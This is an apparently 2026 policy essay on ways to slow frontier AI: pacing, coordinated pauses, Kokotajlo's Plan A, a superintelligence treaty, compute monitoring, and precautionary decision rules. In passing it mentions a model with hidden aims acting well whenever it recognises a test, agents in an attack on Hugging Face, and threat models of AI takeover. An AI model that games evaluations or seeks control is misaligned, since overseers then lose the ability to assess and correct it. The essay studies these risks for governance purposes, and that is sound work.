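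The plan depends on good tests. Testers can check fairly directly whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous germ. Loss of control is harder to test for, because a capable model with hidden aims might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Amodei worries that regulators often lack the information they need. In 2023 and 2024 he saw a high risk that a law of this kind would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic favoured transparency rules. He now thinks the dangers are definite enough to justify binding rules.

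A check before release also misses what models do inside the company, as in the attack on Hugging Face. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) partly addressed this by setting out five principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), these would require developers to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.

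Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that nobody would supervise the regulator and that the largest companies would write the rules to keep competitors out (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) collects his and other hostile reactions). Anthropic's lobbying gives the complaint some support. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's charge that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would have overridden much state law and made it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz doubts that the draft was clearly better than no law, though he notes that Amodei opposes broad pre-emption of the states in his November essay.

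If Congress set a reasonable standard for blocking, the plan would pass the observation and enforcement tests for developers in the United States, who could not opt out. It would not cover a model that a foreign company trained and used abroad. Congress would first have to pass the law, and a president who has so far preferred voluntary promises would have to sign it.

### Pacing the frontier

Even a strict testing regime could fall behind if models improved faster than the tests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safeguards and institutions can keep up. Companies would go on training models. He set out three steps in September:

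- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can examine the training process as well as finished models, and report incidents. Some banks already have supervisors working alongside their staff.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

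Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show how powerful ones go wrong. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

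His November essay adds a speed limit that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Anthropic* (2026), reports that regulators could extend the wait and that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If a generation of models takes 90 days to build, a 90-day wait could at most double the cycle, and a 14-day wait could lengthen it by at most 16%. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers and older models would keep working. The rule limits how often new models can contribute to research, but not how much each one improves on the last.

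The proposal for industry coordination faces a legal obstacle because competitors who agree to slow down their products may look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

His position on China creates a larger difficulty. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Yet he says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If they slowed down alone, they could lose that lead before gaining the year or two he wants. Export controls and better protection against theft might lengthen the lead, but otherwise pacing would need an agreement with China to achieve what he hopes for. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step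 Plan* reports that he concedes such an agreement would be considerably harder than the other steps.

Anthropic has delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. But Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed pacing but thinks research is unlikely to slow. He suggests that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would reduce misuse, but a company could still use the withheld model to build the next one, which is the process Amodei most fears.

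Mowshowitz has a more basic disagreement with Amodei, who wants a "race to the top" in which a leading company's good practices spread to its rivals. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that a leading company also makes its rivals race harder towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's standards remain far too low. Both effects are plausible, and neither man offers a way to measure which is larger. Voluntary pacing would pass the test of speed, and it would pass the test of observation wherever evaluators had full access. But it has no penalties, and a company that joins can lose ground to one that doesn't.

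### Pausing when a model fails a test

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme to spare a cautious developer from stopping alone:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, does the same with similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
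4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

This addresses the weakness of Anthropic's abandoned pledge, because the leader's competitors would stop too. The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes companies comply. The weakest relies on public pressure, and Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the others. Developers could instead sign a contract with financial penalties, though a rich company might pay the penalty and continue. They could all hire the same auditor, who would tell them when to pause and resume. Or a law could require pauses, and a regulator could investigate and fine offenders.

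Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising, since it would be much more reliable than public pressure and easier to arrange than a law. But companies may not want to give one organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett also worry about competition law, though they think separate contracts between each developer and a third party might avoid the problem. They note that governments have exempted other industries on matters of public importance.

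They do not settle what counts as failing, which is the hardest question. If the threshold is too low, the industry will stop constantly, and if it is too high, a dangerous model will pass. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that is easy to agree on while nobody has to define "sufficiently". A company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test because the pause would let it catch up.

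The scheme could work fast enough, since an auditor could notify every participant within hours, and a law would make it enforceable. Its weak point is coverage. Alaga and Schuett accept that even one developer outside the scheme might cause severe harm. Governments could still start by clarifying how competition law treats such agreements, a much smaller political step than a treaty.

### Christiano's case for slowing down now

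The most alarming reason for haste comes from Christiano's Hinton Lectures of November 2026, which describe a high risk of AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months. His 50% estimate assumes developers take the fastest and easiest path, and he expects them to be more careful. He hopes the true probability is much lower, but still considers the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policies.

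Christiano says there are no comparable past events from which to calculate such a risk, and that other people might reasonably put it at 10% or 90%. His conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number, because even a 10% chance that humanity permanently loses control would justify very expensive precautions, provided they worked.

He thinks the attack on Hugging Face came close to the pattern a takeover attempt would follow. It lacked two important elements, since the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim at complete control. He considers the available fixes for misbehaviour promising but partial. He therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most. He also asks for greater transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

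These institutions resemble the ones Amodei wants, but Christiano's purpose is to build a working brake before anyone needs it. He doesn't think shutting AI down would be easy. Amodei's view of 2023 suggests an objection to slowing down immediately. If researchers learn more from more capable models, a month of delay in 2028 may be more useful than a month now. Developers who slow down early may also have used up their lead or the public's patience by then. But inspectors, secure data centres and international agreements take time to put in place, which is a reason to start on them now. It is a weaker reason to slow training before they exist.

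Transparency would help with observation, and shared standards could bring in more companies. Enforcement would depend on governments making the standards binding. They would first have to believe that the danger is a few years away at most.

### Plan A

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, has worked out in detail what an international slowdown might look like. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the proposal, called Plan A. The United States and China would make a deal that postponed superintelligence until about 2040, and other countries with large AI programmes or important chip suppliers would eventually join. It has four principles:

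- Governments prohibit sudden leaps driven by AI systems that automate AI research.
- Data centres used for frontier research publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques. Those that serve customers remain private.
- Companies in several countries may catch up with the leaders, so that no government or company has a monopoly.
- If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing capacity that the other has built since signing.

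The last principle addresses a danger of any long slowdown. Factories would keep making chips, so if the deal failed after several years, the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute. Kokotajlo proposes remote switches controlled by the rival, or data centres in third countries. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy its rival's new machines without bombing the rival's homeland.

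Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1% to 1% more. AI would keep advancing until the mid-2030s, when developers would pause with systems that were better than top human experts. Researchers would then use those systems to study how to make superintelligence safe, and if they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. The economy might double every year, and 8% of Americans would have jobs by 2036–37, with a public dividend replacing lost wages.

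Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply only about a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He defends the plan only as the least bad option he knows.

Publishing research is the plan's weakest point. It would let outsiders find unsafe practices and hidden biases, but it would also give a secret project every new method. Kokotajlo argues that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with much larger open ones. That seems plausible while the open projects keep advancing, but less so once they pause. The leading country would also have to give away its secrets, which its security agencies would resist.

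On paper, Plan A passes more tests than any framework in force. It would be easy to observe, and the threat of destruction would be a much stronger penalty than a fine. Its weakness is the incentive to join, because both governments would have to prefer a shared pace to a chance of winning. It may also come too late. In the scenario, a president faces the decision in 2028 or 2029, but Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American research would also slow Chinese research, much of which builds on American work. As a first step, Congress might require developers to use no more than 20% of their compute for research and the rest for serving customers.

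### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Barnett's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a complete halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that could last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Its main rules follow the outline that Barnett considers, with figures for the limits:

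- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- Governments find and register existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments prohibit research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the monitoring.

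The ban would start at a hundredth of the training compute threshold in California's law and a tenth of the one in the AI Act. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about four and five times the permitted compute, respectively. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The United States and China would lead the treaty's governing council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance. Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Checking research would be harder, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so officials could interview them.

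Countries that joined the treaty would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If a country outside the treaty pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then use "other means at their disposal" to stop it, which could include sabotage or military force. The researchers think such pressure is necessary because partial agreements would cause only a short delay. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps two years after a halt by both countries. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders has the same problem, because it would permanently ban superintelligence only in the United States.

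Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse some of the monitoring. Existing chips would survive, so a country that broke the agreement could move quickly. They believe the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they accept that the political will does not exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

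The treaty would have broad coverage and could be enforced against small countries, but nobody could punish the United States or China for violating it without risking war. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has scientific and public support. This suggests that a halt would have some legitimacy, but it would need much more if two powers imposed it on everyone else for decades.

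### How compute monitoring works and why it wears out

Plan A and the treaty both rely on monitoring chips. Training compute is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and the time they run. An inspector who knows where the chips are and how long they have run can therefore calculate the largest model anyone could have trained on them, without seeing the developer's code.

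Advanced chips are unusually easy to trace. A few companies dominate the supply chain, including ASML in the Netherlands, which makes machines essential to chip production, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips. Large data centres also use enough electricity to be noticeable. Inspectors with physical access can try to establish whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Engineers are working on tamper-resistant devices that could do this remotely, but these are at an early stage, and an owner who has hidden a chip could refuse to install them.

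The limit of 16 chips keeps unmonitored owners well short of the ban at 10^24 FLOP. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly half an H100's rated speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, whereas a cluster of 10,000 would need little more than two days. The limit is less useful against smaller breaches, because the same 16 chips could pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks.

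Better algorithms gradually undermine all this. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is the slow end of the range that Barnett cites. The figures below apply that rate to a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today, assuming that chips don't improve.

| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on 16 unmonitored chips |
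|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days |

After about 4.2 years the model would need less than 10^22 FLOP, and anyone could legally train it without permission. The authorities could tighten the rules by a factor of three each year, but the limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The authorities would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if possible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

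This is why they want to ban research. If a ban slowed the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the same erosion would take about 17 or 18 years instead of four. Most of a long treaty's protection would therefore come from the research ban, the part inspectors are least able to check. Inspectors can look for the land and power that a data centre needs, but a new algorithm may need only a few talented people and enough chips for experiments.

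Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar calculation. He uses an estimate that the compute required halves every eight months. If the leaders stopped, a rogue project with 10% of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Kokotajlo's team also places 1% of compute outside large data centres. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, although AI systems could speed it up. He tentatively concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of sustaining a pause for at least a few years, but that sustaining one for decades may be impossible.

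### Is restraint desirable?

People often conflate whether a slowdown would be good with whether it could happen. Carlsmith separates the two questions by first imagining a slowdown that works perfectly, with no cheating or abuse of power. Even this would have a downside, because it would delay safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much future generations count.

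Suppose a year of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. That gain of two percentage points easily exceeds either cost. If the research would instead cut the chance from 1% to 0.95%, the gain of 0.05 points is smaller than both costs. How quickly the risk falls matters more than how high it starts. Bostrom argues that if only people alive today count, even a perfect slowdown should last a few years at most. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and expects the first few years to bring large gains in safety, so he would accept a slowdown of several years and possibly many more. He also criticises campaigners who would keep a ban until somebody proves that AI is safe, since waiting has risks too.

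Real slowdowns have further disadvantages, and Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. A national regulator can approve aircraft without owning any, but rival states have no neutral regulator. An international slowdown could therefore push countries towards a single shared project, or towards one military power that enforces the rules. The surveillance needed to stop secret research would be frightening in itself. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That is a fair point, but it shows only that the alternative may be worse, not that their treaty would be safe. Kokotajlo's plan deals with the problem more directly by letting many companies reach the same level.

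Careful countries could also lose ground to careless or authoritarian ones. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have often been too reluctant to admit this. If democracies slow down alone, they may give up their lead, and even a joint slowdown can give a rival time to catch up. This concern is strongest against long national pauses and has little force against brief delays or inspections that don't change who is ahead.

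Together, these arguments favour a limited slowdown over a permanent halt. Safety research is likely to gain most in the first few years, which is also when monitoring works best. After that, the benefits of waiting become less certain, while surveillance and the temptation to cheat both grow.

### Is it feasible?

Carlsmith considers international restraint difficult but not hopeless, partly because states may have less reason to race than it seems. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50% risk of extinction, and the risk is 60% if its rival gets there first. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too. But if the rival is willing to wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and few benefits would justify that. As with two competing developers, expecting a rival to race can therefore cause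 a race, and a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will race regardless.

An agreement would also need a way to end. Somebody would have to decide when the next model is safe enough to build, and the evidence may include the developer's most valuable secrets. An American regulator could keep those secrets from other companies, but an international body would employ Chinese and American experts, and each government would expect its rival to learn everything the inspectors saw. Kokotajlo would avoid the problem by publishing the secrets, and Scher and colleagues would postpone it by keeping the ban in place. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems might one day check the evidence without revealing it, but nobody has shown that both governments would trust those systems.

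Carlsmith calls the need for widespread political will the first and most important obstacle. He expects political will to grow as AI changes people's lives and the evidence of danger becomes clearer, and he compares the effort required with the Allied mobilisation in the Second World War. The war shows that governments can act on that scale, but the Allies could see their enemy, and most joined only after an attack or a clear threat. By the time the danger from AI is as clear, better algorithms may have made even small clusters of chips dangerous. Governments that want the option of slowing down would therefore have to start registering chips and developing monitoring devices before agreeing whether to slow down.

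## How to decide when neither the risk nor the future rules are known

Governments and developers have to make decisions, including whether to prepare for a possible slowdown, without knowing how dangerous the next model will be or which laws and treaties will apply when it is ready.

### Von Neumann's answer

In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), John von Neumann thought that nobody could solve this kind of problem in advance. He traced the danger to the limited size of the earth. Since the eighteenth century, industrial countries had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and forming larger political units. By 1955, weapons and industry were starting to affect the whole planet, so there was little room left to expand.

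He rejected a ban on the most dangerous technologies as a "pseudosolution". In an essay that Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints with comments, he argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any line between them would probably disappear within a decade. The harmful ones have military uses, so a ban would reward whoever broke it and would need worldwide enforcement. But an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if states had already settled the conflicts that made such an authority necessary. He also thought that people would accept a ban only after the disasters it was meant to prevent. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", together with new political forms that he did not try to describe.

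Von Neumann refused to give a complete recipe because people are bad at predicting how technology will change society. In the closing passage, which appears in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he wrote that most first guesses are wrong and advised readers not to take present difficulties or proposed reforms too seriously. He said he could specify only the human qualities required, which were "patience, flexibility, intelligence". Some of his own guesses were wrong. He expected large-scale control of the climate within a few decades and thought energy might be free by then, though he correctly predicted the spread of automation.

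His case against bans is too strong. The Montreal Protocol later worked, although CFCs were easier to ban because they had substitutes and little military value. A more serious weakness is that a series of small decisions is safe only if people can correct the bad ones. If each of a thousand decisions carried a 0.1% chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. Good judgement therefore requires some rule about which risks to take.

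### Why forecasts of AI risk don't settle the matter

Which decision rule to use depends on how much people know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, as at a roulette table, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but can't give them precise probabilities. Under ignorance, they can't even list all the outcomes. Deep uncertainty covers both uncertainty and ignorance, and means that informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes.

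Forecasts of AI risk fit this description. Christiano thinks others could reasonably put the chance of a takeover much higher or lower than he does. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) find no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction, and note that most experts who warn of it don't claim that it is high. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that many researchers took the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure the risk itself.

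Forecasts of the technology itself are little better. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The scenarios range from a plateau to accelerating progress. The OECD gave them no probabilities and thought the evidence could not rule any out. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic has accelerated makes an early plateau less likely, but it doesn't show how long the acceleration will last.

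More research will not necessarily produce the proof that sceptics want. Nielsen points out that if people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not require superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would also prompt action that might prevent the disaster it predicted. He contrasts AI with the atomic bomb, where Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein could tell President Roosevelt which materials would split and why that would cause an explosion. These are good reasons not to demand a complete account of the danger, but they would also protect a false alarm from refutation, so people who warn of AI still need to say what evidence would reduce their concern. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face provide some evidence of how present systems fail.

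The rules are as hard to forecast as the risk. A developer that starts training a model in December 2026 can't know whether the new Congress will pass a federal law, whether that law will override California's, or how often the European Commission will use its new powers. The risk and the rules also affect each other, because a serious accident would probably change the law and a strict law might prevent the accident.

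### Expected value

The standard method for decisions under risk is to maximise expected value. The decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible result of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. The method counts the benefits of going ahead as well as the dangers, and it explains why a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a likely gain.

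Cost–benefit analysis works badly when the probabilities are guesses. Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing about climate change, quotes the economist John Broome's view that using it under such large uncertainties would be "self-deception". The values assigned to outcomes can be as doubtful as the probabilities. Economists usually discount future costs by a few per cent a year. At 5%, losing all the property in Denmark, once valued at about $238 billion, would count for about $6 if it happened in 500 years. Discounting matters less for an AI disaster in the near future, since the same rate reduces a loss ten years away by only 39%. But it would remove nearly all the value of distant generations, who are a large part of what some writers want to protect.

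Gardiner also noticed that some critics demanded rigorous proof from climate models but trusted economic models with no better record. It is easy to be inconsistent about AI in the same way. Someone who dismisses forecasts of an AI takeover as guesswork should be equally strict about forecasts that AI will cure most diseases.

People who don't know how likely a disaster is can still use the method to calculate how likely it would have to be to change their decision. Sometimes people who disagree widely about the probability all put it on the same side of that threshold.

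### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with missing evidence through some form of the precautionary principle, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) separates weak versions from strong ones. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, which says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures because full scientific certainty is lacking. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to this. Under the strong version, any credible possibility of harm justifies strict regulation, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, and the people who want to go ahead often have to prove that their activity is safe.

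Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Requiring long drug trials protects patients from unsafe drugs, but it also delays good ones, and some patients who would have benefited die. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout, and it is unclear whether this prevented more illness than it caused through anxiety and depression.

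The objection applies to AI. A strong precautionary principle would prohibit training a system that might escape control, but it would also prohibit a long delay, because people might die of diseases that the system could have cured. It would also stop a democracy from pausing alone if a careless rival might then take the lead. Sunstein believes the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some dangers and ignore others. For example, they feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind. Campaigners against AI can overlook the harm delay could cause, and people preoccupied with China can overlook the dangers of the technology.

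In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Sachs replies that the strong principle is meant to make companies investigate the dangers of their products before harm occurs, and that it doesn't require anyone to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. This answers the charge of paralysis well, because officials then know who must produce the evidence. But they still have to decide how much evidence, such as test results, is enough, because nobody could prove that a model will never cause a disaster.

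Gardiner tried to rescue the principle in 2006 by limiting when it applies. He started from maximin, a rule that ranks each option by its worst possible result and picks the one whose worst result is least bad. Maximin is too timid as a general rule, because it would give up a large gain to avoid a slightly worse outcome. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner would use it only when four conditions hold:

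- People have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that the rule rejects could have unacceptable results.
- The dangers are realistic.

Superintelligence clearly meets the condition about probabilities. The 2026 incidents make loss of control more realistic than it once seemed, although it is still speculative that a break-in could lead to a takeover. Almost everyone would find extinction unacceptable. The condition about gains is the most disputed. A healthy person in a rich country might happily give up faster progress, while someone with an incurable disease might not.

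The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum. A worldwide halt might do this if governments could enforce it without creating a tyranny, but a halt by one company does not, because its rivals could still build the dangerous system. Gardiner's rule therefore supports collective restraint more clearly than it supports stopping alone.

Even cautious people may disagree about which rule is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. A chemical might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists hold three opinions: only the chemical will save the lake, the lake will recover anyway, or it will die whatever anyone does. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the results are:

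| | Only the chemical works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Another cautious rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best possible result in the same circumstances. Adding the chemical could be at most 5 worse than the alternative, while doing nothing could be at most 7 worse, so minimax regret recommends adding it. The two rules could disagree in a similar way about whether a company should use a powerful AI system to search for flaws in its own security.

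Other critics doubt that any single rule can express what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does. The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks that a precisely stated precautionary principle is incoherent, a more technical objection that Stewart discusses in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025). Proofs of such incoherence depend on assumptions about rational choice, and a defender of the principle can reject one of them. Hopster, another philosopher, keeps the principle as a fallback for when cost–benefit analysis gives no answer.

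Caution could remain reasonable even if forecasts improved. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better justified by giving extra weight to bad outcomes, even when their probabilities are known, than by a dislike of unknown probabilities. Ordinary choices suggest that people do give bad outcomes extra weight. Sunstein notes that most would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's expected loss is only $19.80.

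### Robust choices and open options

Robust choice means looking for options that turn out tolerably across many plausible futures, even if they are not the best in any of them. Engineers use this approach for reservoirs and flood defences, which have to last for decades in a climate nobody can forecast exactly. They describe a range of futures, test each plan in all of them, identify the conditions that make it fail, and change the plan to prevent the failure.

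Xavier applies the idea to public institutions, whose AI rules should remain usable whether progress slows, continues at about its present rate or speeds up. Protecting model weights from theft is robust by this test because it helps in every case. A compute threshold fixed by statute is fragile because it fails if algorithms improve quickly. The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about the law. A developer that keeps good records of its tests and incidents will be ready for most statutes Congress might pass, and would lose little if Congress passed none.

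The result of robust choice depends on which futures people put on the list, and under deep uncertainty the decisive one may be missing. The method can also favour harmless measures that achieve little. Nearly everyone can support more research and better reporting, but neither will stop a company from training a dangerous model.

Keeping options open, as Collingridge advised, is one way to make a decision more robust. An irreversible step has a hidden drawback, because people can't revise it in light of what they learn afterwards. A company that is unsure whether to publish a model's weights can first offer the model from its own servers for a year and see what problems users find.

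Waiting can close off options, though governments often assume it keeps them open. In 1992 the United States accepted the aim of stabilising its emissions, but it kept investing in equipment that made later targets harder to meet. Gardiner warned that the argument for merely adapting to climate change could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way. Data centres could have the same effect. Once investors have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them and customers depend on what they produce, a limit that would have cost little if set earlier may look too expensive.

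### Acting early or waiting for evidence

According to Xavier, the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts published in February 2026, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench weak or badly designed rules, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The case for acting early is strongest when harm would be irreversible and protection takes years to build. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to act, based on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal status. If such a duty exists, governments would still have to work out which regulation works, but they could not use uncertainty as a complete excuse for inaction.

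Early action may also cost less than people expect. Gardiner quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on an estimate that cutting carbon emissions would permanently reduce American output by 2%, which would have delayed the doubling of average income by only two years, from 2060 to 2062. Nobody has a similarly reliable figure for AI, and a long halt could cost far more. The example is a better argument for testing and monitoring, which take up only a small part of a developer's budget, than for a halt.

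The case for waiting is that early rules are often wrong, as von Neumann would have expected. Partly for this reason, Amodei preferred transparency rules to binding tests in 2023. Rules can also stay in force after the assumptions behind them stop being true, and they can protect the companies that have learned to comply.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, expect it to change the economy over decades and consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy. They would rather make society resilient, so that it can limit damage and recover from it whatever the cause, than try to keep powerful models in a few hands. Their approach includes stronger computer defences and better incident reporting. They also fear that concentrating AI in a few companies would create single points of failure.

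Resilience is a robust choice because most of these measures would be worthwhile even if AI progress stopped. It also requires early action, since people have to build defences before an attack. It is much less convincing as the only policy, because people can't recover from a permanent loss of control the way a hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack. Gardiner similarly thought that any sensible climate policy would include adaptation but not rely on it alone. Preventive measures impose gradual costs that people can plan for, whereas unprevented damage may strike suddenly and arbitrarily. Societies will have time to adapt if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, but they may not if METR's measurements are a better guide.

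Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, as a middle course between acting and waiting. Weak evidence of harm might justify research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. American states have reached the disclosure stage. But people tend to argue about each step only when it is due, and by then some of them have a great deal to lose. A conditional commitment settles the next step in advance.

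### A worked example

Suppose a developer could train a new system that may be benign or dangerous. Proceeding is worth +100 to the world if the system is benign and −1,000 if it is dangerous. Stopping is worth 0 in both cases. The developer can also proceed under a conditional commitment to stop, testing the system at each stage. The tests and delays reduce the value by 20, so this option is worth +80 if the system is benign. If the system is dangerous, the developer stops in time, but wasted work and any early damage make the result −100.

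If p is the chance that the system is dangerous, the expected values are:

- Proceeding: 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p.
- Stopping: 0.
- Proceeding under the commitment: 80 × (1 − p) − 100p = 80 − 180p.

The commitment is better than proceeding without one when p is above about 2% (920p > 20), and better than stopping when p is below about 44% (180p < 80).

| Chance of danger | Proceed | Proceed under the commitment | Stop |
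|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 78 | 0 |
| 5% | 45 | 71 | 0 |
| 20% | −120 | 44 | 0 |
| 40% | −340 | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | −450 | −10 | 0 |

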